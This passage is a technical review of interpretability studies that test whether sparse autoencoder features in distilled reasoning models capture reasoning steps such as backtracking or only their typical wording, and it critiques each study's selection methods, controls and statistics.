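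Finding 46 features by hand reading is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers took the word list, the scores and the passages from the same dataset, so they never checked whether a feature is also active in ordinary text that uses the same words. They also don't report how many of 200 randomly chosen features would have passed the same reading. A reader who sees many passages full of "wait" and "perhaps" may well find a pattern of doubt in them, even if the feature responds to something else.

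A repeat of the search on a second reasoning model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, found features with similar activation patterns for uncertainty, exploration and reflection. This makes it less likely that the candidates are an artifact of one sparse autoencoder. But it doesn't show whether the features represent reasoning or only the words associated with it, because both searches looked for features that activate near those words.

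### Contrasting two kinds of text

Researchers can also find candidate features without choosing words, by comparing each feature's activity on reasoning text and general text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this with the SAE of Galichin and colleagues in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* Their reasoning text was either a set of difficult mathematics problems with chains of thought or a set of general questions with written reasoning. Their general text came from the Pile, a large text collection. They sampled 1,000 texts from each dataset and cut them into pieces of 64 tokens.

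For each piece they recorded the feature's highest activation at any token, then computed Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages in units of their spread:

d_i = (average on reasoning text − average on other text) / s

where s is the pooled standard deviation. If a feature's highest activation averages 3 on reasoning text and 1 on other text, and s is 2.5, then d is 0.8 (invented numbers again). They ranked all the features by d and kept the top 100.

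For the 8B student, these 100 features had an average d of 0.68 on the mathematics set and 0.78 on the general set, which are medium effects by the usual conventions. Their activations on reasoning text and other text still overlap a lot. If the activations followed bell curves of equal width, a feature with a d of 0.68 would be more active on a random piece of reasoning text than on a random piece of other text about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

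Taking the maximum keeps the method from favouring long texts or frequently repeated words, but a single "wait" among 64 tokens can then give the whole piece a high value. Chains of thought also differ from general text in more than reasoning, including subject, format and style. Ma and colleagues therefore treat the 100 features as hypotheses. Their later tests showed that inserting a few tokens was enough to activate many of them.

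In *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to remove such stylistic differences by contrasting verbal and symbolic accounts of the same solution. They had GPT-4.1 write both for each of 100 mathematics problems. For 5⁵ ÷ 5⁴ − 5³ + 5² · 5¹, the verbal account describes simplifying the terms with the same base, then adding and subtracting. The symbolic account is the calculation itself, which ends in 5 − 125 + 125 = 5.

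They then ran both accounts through the 8B student, using the layer 15 SAE from Llama Scope R1, and averaged each feature's strength over the tokens of each account. With v_p and s_p for the averages on the verbal and symbolic accounts of problem p, their first formula was

score = (1/N) Σ_p |v_p − s_p|

A comma feature should be about equally active in both accounts and so score low. Two punctuation features in the reported examples did behave this way. Feature 462 ("relationship statements involving variables") was much more active in the verbal account, and feature 15593 ("numeric expressions and mathematical components") was much more active in the symbolic one.

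Over all 100 problems, however, the formula returned so many irrelevant features that the researchers had difficulty finding useful ones. They suspect the SAE's training text, which was a single mathematical corpus, because SAEs with more varied training text didn't have the problem. Their solution was to take the absolute value after averaging:

score = |(1/N) Σ_p (v_p − s_p)|

If a feature that activates on commas is stronger by 1 in the verbal account of one problem and by 1 in the symbolic account of the next, the first formula gives 1 and the second gives 0. The second formula keeps only features that are consistently stronger in one kind of account.

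Li and colleagues recommend six of the resulting features for steering, including feature 15593. But the prose and formula accounts both contain the reasoning that solves the problem, so the subtraction cancels out whatever they share, including any feature that tracks the logic of the solution regardless of notation. The method is suited to finding features that distinguish prose from formulas. It is unlikely to find features for backtracking, because the researchers deliberately used short solutions rather than long chains of thought.

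### Selecting by the words a feature promotes

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, look at a feature's output. They object that a feature can be strongly active at reasoning words without being able to produce the behaviour. They wanted features that control five strategies: understanding the problem, planning, backtracking, verifying by another method, and reasoning from a hypothesis.

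The researchers first chose keywords for each strategy. One of them read 100 answers by Qwen3-8B to AIME problems and collected 50 passages per strategy, which took three to four hours. The researchers then took the most frequent words in these passages and kept the ones that reflect the strategy. The keywords are "earlier", "previous", "initial" and "back" for backtracking, and "maybe", "perhaps", "assume", "suppose" and "if" for hypotheses.

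Next they estimated how much each feature raises the logit of each token, using a method known as the logit lens:

L_i,v = W_dec,i · u_v

Here u_v is the vector that the model's final step uses to compute the logit of token v. The dot product is large when the feature's direction is close to that of u_v, and adding such a feature to the residual stream should make v more likely. One matrix multiplication gives the values for every feature and every token. Fang and colleagues kept a feature if at least two of its ten most promoted tokens were keywords for the strategy with values above 0.1. Their own SAE for the 8B student also has 65,536 features, and 143 of them met this criterion.

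They ranked these features by steering the model with each one and having GPT-4o judge whether the next 512 tokens showed more of the strategy. For comparison, they also selected 143 features using ReasonScore. Of the features selected by promoted words, 61% could control a strategy, compared with 33% of those selected by ReasonScore. On Qwen3-8B, the figures were 52% and 27%.

This is good evidence that the words a feature promotes predict its effect on the text better than its activity near reasoning words does. The size of the gap is less certain because the test favored the first method. Fang and colleagues trained their main SAEs on the last layer, where a feature's direction feeds almost directly into the logits, whereas Galichin and colleagues designed ReasonScore with layer 19 in mind. The test also counted only the five strategies that had supplied the keywords, and ReasonScore's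 list includes words like "therefore" that belong to none of them.

In Qwen3-8B, the method found few features in the early layers and many in the later ones. Fang and colleagues take this to mean that the model represents abstract reasoning concepts mainly in its deeper layers. But the formula leaves out everything that later layers do to a feature, so it may miss early-layer features that affect the output indirectly.

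### What each method favours

| Source | What is compared | Layer of the 8B student | Features kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galichin and colleagues | Tokens near ten words and other tokens in the same dataset | 19 | 200, of which 46 after reading |
| Ma and colleagues | Chains of thought and general text | 19 | 100 |
| Li and colleagues | Verbal and symbolic accounts of one solution | 15 | 6 recommended for steering |
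| Fang and colleagues | The tokens a feature promotes and a keyword list | Last | 143 before ranking |

ReasonScore is based on the assumption that reasoning happens close to the ten words, so it tends to give lower scores to features for the content of a check. For example, if the student writes "Wait" and then spends 200 tokens recalculating a sum, a feature that stays active throughout the recalculation is mostly active outside the window, which lowers its score. A feature that stops right after the word avoids this penalty. The student can also check a result without using any listed word, as in "Substituting 12 back into the equation gives 0, as required." Activity during such a check also lowers a feature's score.

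Choosing features by reasoning words favours features about words, and the entropy term also favours those that respond to the whole class of reasoning words. "Wait" and "hmm" often signal doubt, but "therefore" introduces a conclusion, so a feature specific to doubt might be active around only a few of the ten words. A feature active around just two of them keeps 43% of its inside share. One active around all ten keeps its full share, although what the ten words most obviously have in common is that they link or open steps in an argument.

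The other methods have related problems. Comparing chains of thought with general text relies on reasoning being the main difference between them, but a few stock phrases may separate the two just as well. Selecting features by the words they promote relies on a strategy having a characteristic vocabulary, so it favours features that make the model write those words. Fang and colleagues have some evidence that their features do more than this, because steering with them changed the model's strategy more often than directly raising the keywords' logits did.

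The 46 features may still track more than words, since a feature that tracks doubt would also be active near "wait". A useful control would be to run ReasonScore again with ten equally frequent words that have no link to reasoning, mix the top features with the original 200, and have someone read them all without knowing which list each came from. If the reader judged about as many features from the new list to be "reasoning" features as from the original, those judgments would reflect patterns created by the selection.

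## Whether a candidate feature represents reasoning or its wording

A feature that tracks doubt and a feature that responds to the word "wait" would both do well in the searches described above, because DeepSeek-R1 and its students usually express doubt in such words. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to test the model on text that uses the word without expressing doubt, and on text that expresses doubt in other words. Ma and colleagues ran tests of this kind on candidate features from six language models, including the 8B student, and judged none of the features to be a reasoning feature.

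### Three criteria, applied to "wait"

Ma and colleagues call a feature a genuine reasoning feature if it meets all of these criteria:

- **Reasoning specificity.** The feature is reliably active on text that involves reasoning, and much less active on other text.
- **Non-spurious correlation.** It stays inactive on other text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
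- **Semantic invariance.** Its activity hardly changes when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words and keeps the logic.

A feature that is active only at the word "wait" meets the criterion of specificity, because the word is common in chains of thought and rare in most other text, but it fails the other two criteria. The table compares it with a hypothetical feature for going back on an earlier step. The second and third passages are from *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

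| Passage | Feature for the word "wait" | Feature for going back on a step |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait, I assumed x was positive." | Active | Active |
| "Please wait by the entrance" | Active | Inactive |
| "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" | Inactive | Active |

Chains of thought contain many passages where reasoning appears together with its typical wording. A feature for reasoning and a feature for that wording would both be active on these passages, so comparing chains of thought with general text can't tell the two apart.

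Predicting wrong answers wouldn't separate them either. *Oops, Wait* (2026) found that "therefore" and "so" tend to occur in correct reasoning, while "wait" and "alternatively" often accompany incorrect reasoning. A feature that only detects the word "wait" could thus predict mistakes fairly well without representing doubt. (The analysis is correlational, so it doesn't show that writing "wait" leads to mistakes.)

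### Why an SAE may prefer the word

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect SAEs to find the word more easily than the reasoning. They model an activation from reasoning text as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is the direction of a cue that all reasoning text shares, such as the word "wait", and a is the cue's strength. The random vector g represents everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, such as the phrasing and the division into steps, and b scales it. g has an average squared length of 1 and spreads evenly over k − 1 directions at right angles to v₁ and to each other.

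Suppose the SAE already has a perfect dictionary, with one feature for each of the k directions. It only has to choose the strengths z_i that minimise the squared error plus λ times the sum of their absolute values. Because the directions are at right angles, each strength can be chosen separately. If x_i is the component of h along direction i, the best choice is

z_i = sign(x_i) · max(|x_i| − λ/2, 0)

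The penalty takes λ/2 off the size of every component, and any component smaller than λ/2 becomes zero. It reduces the cue only once, because the cue is a single component, but it reduces the varying part in each of its k − 1 directions. The components in those directions are small, with a typical size of b/√(k − 1).

The theorem puts a limit on how much of the varying part survives. Energy here means squared length, and the varying part has an average energy of b². The share of it that the SAE recovers is, on average, at most

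√(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

u compares the threshold λ/2 with the typical size of a component. With λ/b = 0.2, the threshold is 0.1b. If the variation has 100 dimensions, a typical component is also 0.1b. If it has 900, a typical component is only 0.033b. A component then has to be at least three times the typical size to survive, and on average only two or three of the 900 do. The table also gives the exact share, which follows from a formula in the proof. The last column assumes that the cue is as large as the varying part (a = b).

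| Dimensions of variation | u | Upper limit on the share recovered | Exact share recovered | Share of the cue's energy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 48% | 15% | 81% |
| 400 | 2 | 5.4% | 1.2% | 81% |
| 900 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.04% | 81% |

Top-K SAEs have a similar limit, even though they have no sparsity penalty. With ten active features and 900 dimensions of variation, the SAE recovers at most 19% of the energy in the varying part.

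The weak point of this argument is its interpretation of v₁. Ma and colleagues treat v₁ as a word, but the mathematics requires only that it be the same in all reasoning text. If the model had one stable direction for "an earlier step may be wrong", that direction would also meet this requirement, and the SAE would keep it just as easily. The theorem therefore shows that sparsity favours what is stable over what varies, but experiments are needed to determine whether the stable part represents wording or reasoning.

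The model also assumes that the variation is spread evenly in all directions, which is the hardest case for an SAE. Real variation probably has recurring patterns, and a dictionary of 65,536 features could give a common pattern its own direction. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments and say that it doesn't describe how a real SAE trains.

### Inserting the words into other text

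The first experiment, token injection, tests the criterion of non-spurious correlation. Ma and colleagues started with the 100 features that they had selected by contrast with the Pile, once for the mathematics set, called s1K, and once for the general questions, called General Inquiry. They then took each feature through these steps:

1. Find the single tokens, pairs and triples at which the feature is most active, on average, in the reasoning text.
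2. Take 500 pieces of text from the Pile, each 64 tokens long, and record the feature's highest activation in each.
3. Insert a few of the feature's top tokens into the same pieces and record the highest activations again. There are eight ways of inserting them. Some put three tokens at the start, scatter them through the text or replace random words with them, while others insert pairs, triples, or tokens together with the words that usually precede them.
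4. Compute Cohen's d between the two sets of activations, and classify the feature by the way of inserting that had the largest effect.

This table gives the results for the 8B student.

| Class | Effect of the inserted tokens | Features on s1K | Features on General Inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | d of 0.8 or more | 46 | 25 |
| Partially token-driven | d from 0.5 to 0.8 | 12 | 14 |
| Weakly token-driven | d from 0.2 to 0.5 | 19 | 20 |
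| Context-dependent | d below 0.2, or not statistically significant | 23 | 41 |

On s1K, the inserted tokens had an average effect of 0.90, while the same features had an average d of 0.68 between real chains of thought and Pile text. So a few tokens in a web page raised these features at least as much, relative to their spread, as an actual chain of thought did. On General Inquiry, the inserted tokens had a smaller effect (0.52) than real reasoning text (0.78). The words therefore seem to account for most of the difference on the mathematics set but less of it on the general questions.

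The distilled models aren't unusual in having candidate features that respond to inserted tokens. Across the main experiment's 14 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of candidates responded at least weakly. In the base model Llama-3.1-8B, tested with a different SAE and at a different layer, 83% responded on s1K and 67% on General Inquiry, compared with 77% and 59% in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Two older models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, were much less sensitive, with average effects below 0.3.

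I put little weight on the "weakly token-driven" class. A d of 0.2 is a small effect, and a feature that mostly tracks reasoning could easily respond a little to the words that usually accompany it. The effect is unlikely to be chance, though, with 500 measurements on each side, even after trying eight ways of inserting the tokens. Excluding this class, 58 of the 100 features on s1K and 39 on General Inquiry responded clearly to the words alone.

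Even a clear response doesn't prove that a feature represents only a word. When "Wait" is inserted into a web page, the student model may predict a correction, because corrections often follow that word in its training text. A feature that represents a predicted correction could therefore activate at the inserted word and fade when no correction follows. Ma and colleagues recorded only the highest activation in each piece of text, so this brief response would look the same as a lasting one. Measuring how long the feature stays active after the inserted word would help separate the two cases.

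### Counterexamples from a language model

Features in the context-dependent class need more than a few tokens to activate, but they could still respond to a longer pattern of wording. Ma and colleagues tested them with a second method, LLM-guided falsification, in which a language model (Gemini 3 Pro) tries to refute the idea that a feature tracks reasoning. They examined up to 20 randomly chosen features for each model, layer and dataset.

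Gemini first received the feature's top tokens and several passages of reasoning where the feature was strongly active, with the activation at each token. From these it formed a hypothesis about the pattern that the feature detects. Then it wrote two types of test text, five of each per round:

- **False positives** are texts without reasoning that contain the suspected pattern. One counts as valid if the feature's activation exceeds half of its maximum on the original reasoning passages.
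- **False negatives** are paraphrases of the original passages that keep the reasoning and change the wording. One counts as valid if the feature's activation stays below 5% of that maximum.

The search stopped when it had three valid texts of each type, or after ten rounds. Gemini then reviewed all the results, described what the feature seems to detect, and classified it as a genuine reasoning feature or a confound, a feature for something that merely accompanies reasoning.

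For the 8B student, Gemini examined 20 of the 23 context-dependent features on s1K and 20 of the 41 on General Inquiry. It classified all of them as confounds, with high confidence for 14 on s1K and 19 on General Inquiry. None of the 248 features examined across the 14 main settings was classified as genuine, nor were any of the 117 from three further models, including the base model Llama-3.1-8B.

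One published example is a Gemma-3-4B feature that is active when a writer plans an answer in words like "First, I need to". It was just as active in a text about coring an apple and in one about finding a suitcase at an airport, which is good evidence that it detects a phrase. Other common confounds were openings such as "Let's break down" and "I need to figure out", and formal phrases such as "We are given".

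Some other examples are less convincing. For one feature, the supposedly non-reasoning texts include one in which a person works out whether the car tyres need air by looking up the recommended pressure and deciding which tyre seems low. This is arguably simple reasoning. Some paraphrases also lose part of the original. In one passage, the writer plans how to answer a question about AI research. The paraphrase drops the plan and only reports current trends in the field, so a feature for planning ought to become inactive. However, the same feature also became inactive when Gemini rewrote a subtraction problem about stickers and kept the arithmetic intact.

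### How far the negative result reaches

The 46 features that Galichin and colleagues selected by hand were not tested as a set. Ma and colleagues used the same SAE but chose their candidates by comparison with text from the Pile, and they don't report how much the two lists overlap. ReasonScore is higher for features that are active near reasoning words, so the 46 may well be at least as sensitive to wording as Ma and colleagues' candidates, but this is a guess until someone runs the same tests on them.

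The short inputs are a bigger problem. Sixty-four tokens are less than 2% of the student's average chain of thought on MATH-500. As with short training windows, the input often lacks the earlier step that the model goes back to, so a feature for backtracking would have little chance of becoming a candidate. Ma and colleagues describe the inputs in one place as chunks of 64 tokens and in another as texts truncated to 64 tokens. If they truncated the texts, the inputs contained only the beginning of each chain of thought, where a model usually restates the problem and plans its work. That would explain why so many of the confounds were opening phrases, and the experiment would hardly have tested backtracking.

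The verdicts also depend heavily on Gemini. The activations are measurements, but Gemini wrote the texts, determined what counts as reasoning and whether a paraphrase preserves it, and made the final classification. The paper reports no positive control, meaning a test on a feature known to track reasoning, so it is hard to say whether the procedure would ever classify a feature as "genuine". The verdicts for the 8B student are less certain than most. This model accounts for 7 of the 12 classifications in the main experiment that Gemini made without high confidence.

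A few exceptions are enough to reject a feature, but this strictness probably didn't decide most of the rejections. It would matter more in a long search. In ten rounds Gemini can write 50 texts of each type as counterexamples. If a feature is wrong on only one in ten of them, the chance of at least three valid false positives among 50 is about 89%, so even a fairly good feature would usually fail. But in the statistics that Ma and colleagues give for 153 features, 75% needed no more than two rounds, which means Gemini succeeded at least three times in ten attempts for each type of text. Most of the rejected features therefore failed often.

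The samples could have missed a few exceptions. If 4 of the 41 context-dependent features on General Inquiry represented reasoning, a random sample of 20 would miss all four about 6% of the time. Features that responded to inserted tokens were never tested with paraphrases.

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features selected by contrasting two kinds of text. They don't rule out features that respond to both the wording and the reasoning, or reasoning that the model represents through many features at once. They recommend treating every contrastive feature as a hypothesis until it has passed tests like these. I think the results justify that recommendation but not the stronger claim that the 8B student has no internal representation of doubt or checking.

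Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature can be useful for changing a model's output even when the explanation of its role in the model is wrong, so failing these tests doesn't make a feature useless. They also point out that the right control depends on the claim being tested. A feature described as representing doubt must still activate when the wording changes, but a feature described as a word detector need not.

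### Testing longer passages

Wang and colleagues suggest that the problem with "wait" comes partly from the unit of analysis. An ordinary SAE is trained to reconstruct the activation at one token, which encourages features that represent details of that token. They instead trained a Mean-Chunk SAE to reconstruct the average activation over all the tokens in a passage of 32 to 512 tokens.

To test it, they had a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, write 500 passages for each of five types of reasoning, including backtracking. They used 400 of each type to choose the best feature for that type and kept 100 for the test. The same model wrote two new versions of each test passage, one that kept the reasoning but avoided the usual cue words and one that kept such words but dropped the reasoning. A feature counted as detecting a passage if its activation passed a cutoff that at most 5% of ordinary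 Pile documents had reached.

The Mean-Chunk feature for backtracking detected 66% of the passages without cue words, while the corresponding features from two SAEs trained on single tokens detected less than 5%. This suggests that the activations contain information about backtracking that doesn't depend on a particular word, and that a sparse dictionary can capture it.

But the comparison favours the Mean-Chunk method, because Wang and colleagues built the test around the words that most strongly activated the token-level features. The reasoning passages omit those words, and the passages without reasoning include them. They did not design an equally difficult test around the weaknesses of the Mean-Chunk features. They acknowledge that the test is based on the token-level SAEs, but argue that it reflects a practical need to find reasoning without obvious cue words.

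The result also comes from Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which is not a distilled reasoning model, and from text that the model read rather than wrote. A feature can activate when a character in a passage changes plans but play no part when the model itself abandons a step. For the 8B student, one would have to repeat the test on that model's own chains of thought, using passages where it rechecks a result in plain words.

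### Finished solutions and good reasoning

Some researchers look for features of good reasoning by comparing successful attempts with failed ones. Besides wording, this comparison may be confounded by whether the attempt is finished. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (Nagilla, Manta and colleagues, 2026) studied this in the base model Llama-3.1-8B, not in the distilled model.

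They started from a public collection of attempts that a model had written during reinforcement learning, each with a reward between −1 and 3. They labelled 1,000 attempts with a reward of at least 2 as good reasoning and 1,000 with a reward of at most 0.5 as bad reasoning. They excluded very short or incoherent texts. Then they trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the layer 22 activations for these texts.

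The silhouette score was used to measure how well the SAE separated good from bad. It is close to 1 when two groups form tight, separate clusters and close to 0 when they overlap. The score was 0.005 with all features, and rose to 0.79 when only the features that individually separated the groups were kept and projected onto a map. That rise is partly circular, because the features were chosen for the same property that the score measures.

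They ran several controls to find out what the selected features had in common:

| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| Classifier that sees only words and short phrases | AUC 0.84 |
| The same classifier without digits or cues for answers and structure | AUC 0.83 |
| Classifier that sees only length, a closed reasoning block and a boxed answer | AUC 0.70, ± 0.20 |
| Classifier that sees only length | AUC 0.60 |
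| SAE from Llama Scope, trained on ordinary text | Silhouette 0.012; no feature passed the selection threshold |

AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random good attempt above a random bad one, so guessing gives 0.5. The good attempts were complete much more often. Among them, 99% contained a boxed final answer and all closed the reasoning block, compared with 69% and 83% of the bad attempts. The good attempts were also longer, with a median of 1,211 words compared with 453.

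Nagilla and colleagues' controls show that completeness is a serious confound, but they don't establish the paper's conclusion that completeness largely explains the separation. The estimate for the structural cues is very uncertain, and the text classifier scored almost as well after the researchers removed the answer and structural cues. Something else in the text must also distinguish the two groups. It could be the topic, the style or the quality of the reasoning, and the controls don't separate these possibilities.

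The comparison with the Llama Scope SAE suggests that the separation depends on training an SAE on these particular texts, but the difference could come from selecting the texts by reward or simply from training on mathematical solutions. Nagilla and colleagues say that an SAE trained on unfiltered solutions would settle this. They ran each experiment only once.

The same confound could easily arise with the 8B student. Its chains of thought can be very long, and an attempt that reaches the token limit before the final answer counts as wrong. A feature that activates when the model writes up a result would then seem to mark correct reasoning. The link that *Oops, Wait* found between "therefore" and correct reasoning may have a similar explanation, since "therefore" was one of the most typical expressions in the high-reward attempts that Nagilla and colleagues studied. A fairer comparison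 would use only finished attempts of similar length at the same problem. Any feature that still separated correct from incorrect attempts would also have to pass the insertion and paraphrase tests.

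## Features of whole reasoning steps

A reasoning step such as checking a result or changing plan usually takes at least a sentence, but an ordinary SAE works on one token at a time. The activation at a token can contain information about the whole sentence, but only a few features are active at once. Features for the current word, the formatting and the subject of the problem may therefore displace a feature for "this sentence corrects the last one".

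Several groups have therefore trained SAEs on one vector per reasoning step. In an invented example, pens come in packs of three for 2 dollars, and the model has to find the price of 12 pens. The table shows a four-sentence solution split into steps.

| Step | What a token feature could register | What a step feature could register |
|---|---|---|
| "Twelve pens make 4 packs." | The number 4 | Setting up the calculation |
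| "The cost is 4 × 2 = 6 dollars." | The equals sign | Calculating, or making a mistake |
| "Wait, 4 × 2 is 8, not 6." | The word "Wait" | Correcting an earlier step |
| "So the pens cost 8 dollars." | The word "So" | Stating the answer |

These are only possibilities. A token feature could also respond to the correction, for instance at the last "6", because the model has processed both results by then. A step feature could respond to any sentence that starts with "Wait", whatever follows.

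### From many tokens to one vector

What counts as a step depends on the splitting rule. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) splits text at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, which gives the four steps above. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) splits it at blank lines, so the same solution would be a single step if it were written as one paragraph.

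The simplest way to represent a reasoning step as a vector is to take the activation at its last token. Zhang and colleagues took the activations of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B at the blank line that ends each step, using solutions to 500 mathematics problems, and trained an SAE with 2,048 features on them. GPT-5 sorted the steps into reflection (re-examining an earlier step), backtracking (switching to a new approach) and everything else. On a two-dimensional map of the decoder directions, the features most active for reflection clustered together, as did those most active for backtracking, but the two groups were hard to separate.

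Another option is to average the activations over all the tokens in a step, as Venhoff and colleagues did. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026) also uses averaged activations, but they come from the much older GPT-2 Medium. In that paper, 13 of 256 features are active per example.

### A list of reasoning behaviours

Venhoff and colleagues wanted to list what reasoning models do without choosing the items beforehand. They ran models on 12,102 exam questions from many subjects, split the reasoning into 430,122 sentences, and trained Top-K SAEs on the average activations of each sentence. Each SAE had only 5 to 50 features, with at most three active per sentence. So few features can't describe every detail, so the SAE has to capture the broadest differences between sentences.

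To name a feature, they gave OpenAI's o4-mini 100 of the sentences that activated it most and 100 random sentences from the same group. A second model scored each list on three points: whether it could recognise new members of a category from the description, how well sentences fitted their categories, and how distinct the categories were. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the researchers settled on layer 6 and 15 categories. Four of them are:

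| Category | Sentence that strongly activates it |
|---|---|
| Self-Checking | "Wait, hold on, is that correct?" |
| Result Confirmation | "That seems right." |
| Procedural Step Planning | "Let me write that out step by step." |
| Arithmetic Computation | "Then, 0.1642 273.15 ≈ 0.1642 273 ≈ 44.8 L" |

Other categories cover restating the question, recalling formulas, expressing uncertainty and drawing conclusions. Another covers hypotheses about legal cases, so the SAE separated sentences partly by subject.

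The labels are fairly reproducible. For a 7B model trained by reinforcement learning, a person labelled 15 categories without seeing o4-mini's labels. Eight labels matched, six matched partly and one disagreed. Where they differed, the person tended to name the content ("Calculate physical properties"), while o4-mini tended to name the mental operation ("Applying Known Formulas"). This may be because o4-mini was prompted to look for a "cognitive function".

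Venhoff and colleagues also retrained the SAE for this 7B model from five random starting points. On average, 93% of the features matched a feature in another run with a cosine similarity above 0.7, compared with about 30% for large SAEs. But they report elsewhere that directions within one dictionary often had similarities near 1 to each other. If that also holds here, two unrelated features could pass the 0.7 threshold, and the test would need a comparison with deliberately mismatched pairs.

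### The step-level SAE

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, changed what the SAE has to rebuild. Their sparse vector must allow a decoder to write out the text of the step, given everything that came before it. They split solutions at punctuation or line breaks and process each step as follows:

1. The encoder, a small language model, reads the context C (the question and earlier steps), a separator and the step itself. Its activation at the last position is a dense vector h.
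2. A linear layer with a ReLU turns h into the sparse vector z.
3. The decoder, another small language model, receives C and z and writes the step token by token.

For a step with tokens t_1 to t_T, the training minimises

loss = −(1/T) Σ_i log P(t_i | C, z, t_<i) + λ Σ_j z_j

The first term is small when the decoder assigns a high probability to the original step. The second is the usual sparsity penalty, with λ adjusted automatically to keep the total strength near a target. Because the decoder already has the context, z only needs to hold what the step adds. In the pen example, the context of the third step contains "4 × 2 = 6", so z could store "correct that product" without storing the numbers.

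An ordinary SAE can also provide one vector per step, using its features at the step's last token. But it is trained to reconstruct the activation at that token, whether or not that activation describes the rest of the step. Yang and colleagues also use their encoder's last activation, but their loss trains the encoder to represent the whole step in that vector.

The resulting vectors are not very sparse. On average, 29% of the entries are active in one version and 16% in the other, compared with 0.13% in the SAE of Galichin and colleagues. To check that z leaves out the background, Yang and colleagues decoded vectors in the context of a different problem, and language models judged whether the output repeated the original background. It almost never did, and scores for independence averaged above 4.9 out of 5. However, under the scoring instructions, nonsense also received a high score if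 it repeated nothing, so the test doesn't show that the output preserved the reasoning in the step.

### Predicting whether a step is correct

Yang and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict properties of a step from its vector. A step is correct if its result is valid, and logical if it follows from the earlier steps, whether or not it is correct. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, a program checked the numbers. For MATH-500, GPT-4o-mini judged both properties. The baseline always guesses the more common class.

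| Input to the classifier | Correctness, GSM8K | Correctness, MATH-500 | Logicality, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (majority class) | 70.5% | 70.7% | 55.1% |
| Ordinary SAE, last token | 72.4% | 86.8% | 60.6% |
| Ordinary SAE, all tokens combined | 74.4% | 86.9% | 67.4% |
| Step-level SAE from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 78.6% | 82.7% | 76.6% |
| Step-level SAE from Llama-3.2-1B | 80.6% | 86.2% | 71.9% |

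The step-level vectors are clearly better for predicting logicality and for predicting correctness on GSM8K. But on MATH-500, both ordinary SAEs predict correctness slightly better than either step-level SAE. This doesn't fit the paper's claim that token features miss most information about steps.

High accuracy is also easier to reach when 70% of the steps are correct. A classifier that caught only a third of the wrong steps on GSM8K, and never flagged a correct one, would score about 80%. The step-level vectors predict a step's length and first word almost perfectly, which is expected because the decoder needs both to rebuild the text.

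Neither base model is a distilled reasoning model, and the released versions listed in Miaow-Lab's *SSAE-Checkpoints* use the same two small models. Yang and colleagues used a distilled model only to generate answers. They sampled 16 answers per problem from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and weighted each vote by the correctness that their Qwen-based classifier predicted. This solved one more of the 30 AIME 2024 problems than a plain majority vote did, and made no difference on AIME 2025 or MATH-500. The classifier worked from the text of the answers, so the result doesn't show anything about features inside the distilled model.

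### From words to sentence style

Averaging over a sentence's tokens weakens the signal of a single word, but not of a style that runs through the whole sentence. Suppose a direction for "wait" has strength 10 at one token of a ten-token sentence and 0 at the others, while a direction for informal first-person writing has strength 2 at every token. After averaging, the "wait" direction has strength 1 and the style direction still has strength 2. The word is diluted less in short sentences, such as "Wait, hold on, is that correct?"

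Ma and colleagues found a token-level feature for first-person planning that did not activate on the same reasoning written in the passive voice or the third person. A sentence-level feature could also depend on wording in this way. The descriptions of the 15 categories for the 8B student contain many stock phrases, but that alone is weak evidence of such dependence, because o4-mini was prompted to mention phrases common in the examples.

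The best evidence that a larger unit helps comes from the Mean-Chunk SAE of Wang and colleagues, which detected many backtracking passages that lacked the usual cue words. They also drew 1,000 random features each from this SAE and an ordinary token-level SAE, and counted those whose strongest passages shared a concept that no simple rule about wording could explain. The share was 34.8% for Mean-Chunk and 17.2% for the token-level SAE. Averaging doubled the share, but about two thirds of the Mean-Chunk features still failed the test.

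A variant, Cross-Chunk, predicts the average activation of the neighbouring passage, which should favour information that doesn't depend on exact wording. But neighbouring passages usually share a style as well as a subject, and a correction may end before the next passage begins.

The step-level SAE's loss, by contrast, rewards reproducing the exact words, so two paraphrases of one correction need different vectors for the decoder to reproduce each one. Yang and colleagues also extracted text patterns that predict when each feature is active, and on GSM8K these patterns had a precision of 79% and a recall of 80%. They treat this as a sign that the features are interpretable. It also suggests that many of the features follow recurring wording. In two case studies, changing the vector entries that different steps share mainly altered vocabulary and sentence structure, while swapping the other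 entries changed the order of operations. The vector may therefore represent wording and reasoning partly separately.

A test for sentence style would vary the style and the function of a step independently:

| | Hesitant, first person | Impersonal |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the step | "Wait, I think 4 × 2 is 8, not 6." | "The product is 8, so the stated cost is incorrect." |
| Restates the problem | "Hmm, okay, so I have packs of three pens." | "The shop sells pens in packs of three." |

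A feature for correction should be active on sentences that correct an earlier step, whether or not they sound hesitant. A feature for hesitant style should be active on any hesitant sentence, including those that correct nothing. To compare them, the experimenter would place each sentence after the same earlier steps and match the lengths. Removing cue words such as "wait" isn't enough to separate correction from style, because a sentence without them can still sound hesitant.

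### Information the model has and information it uses

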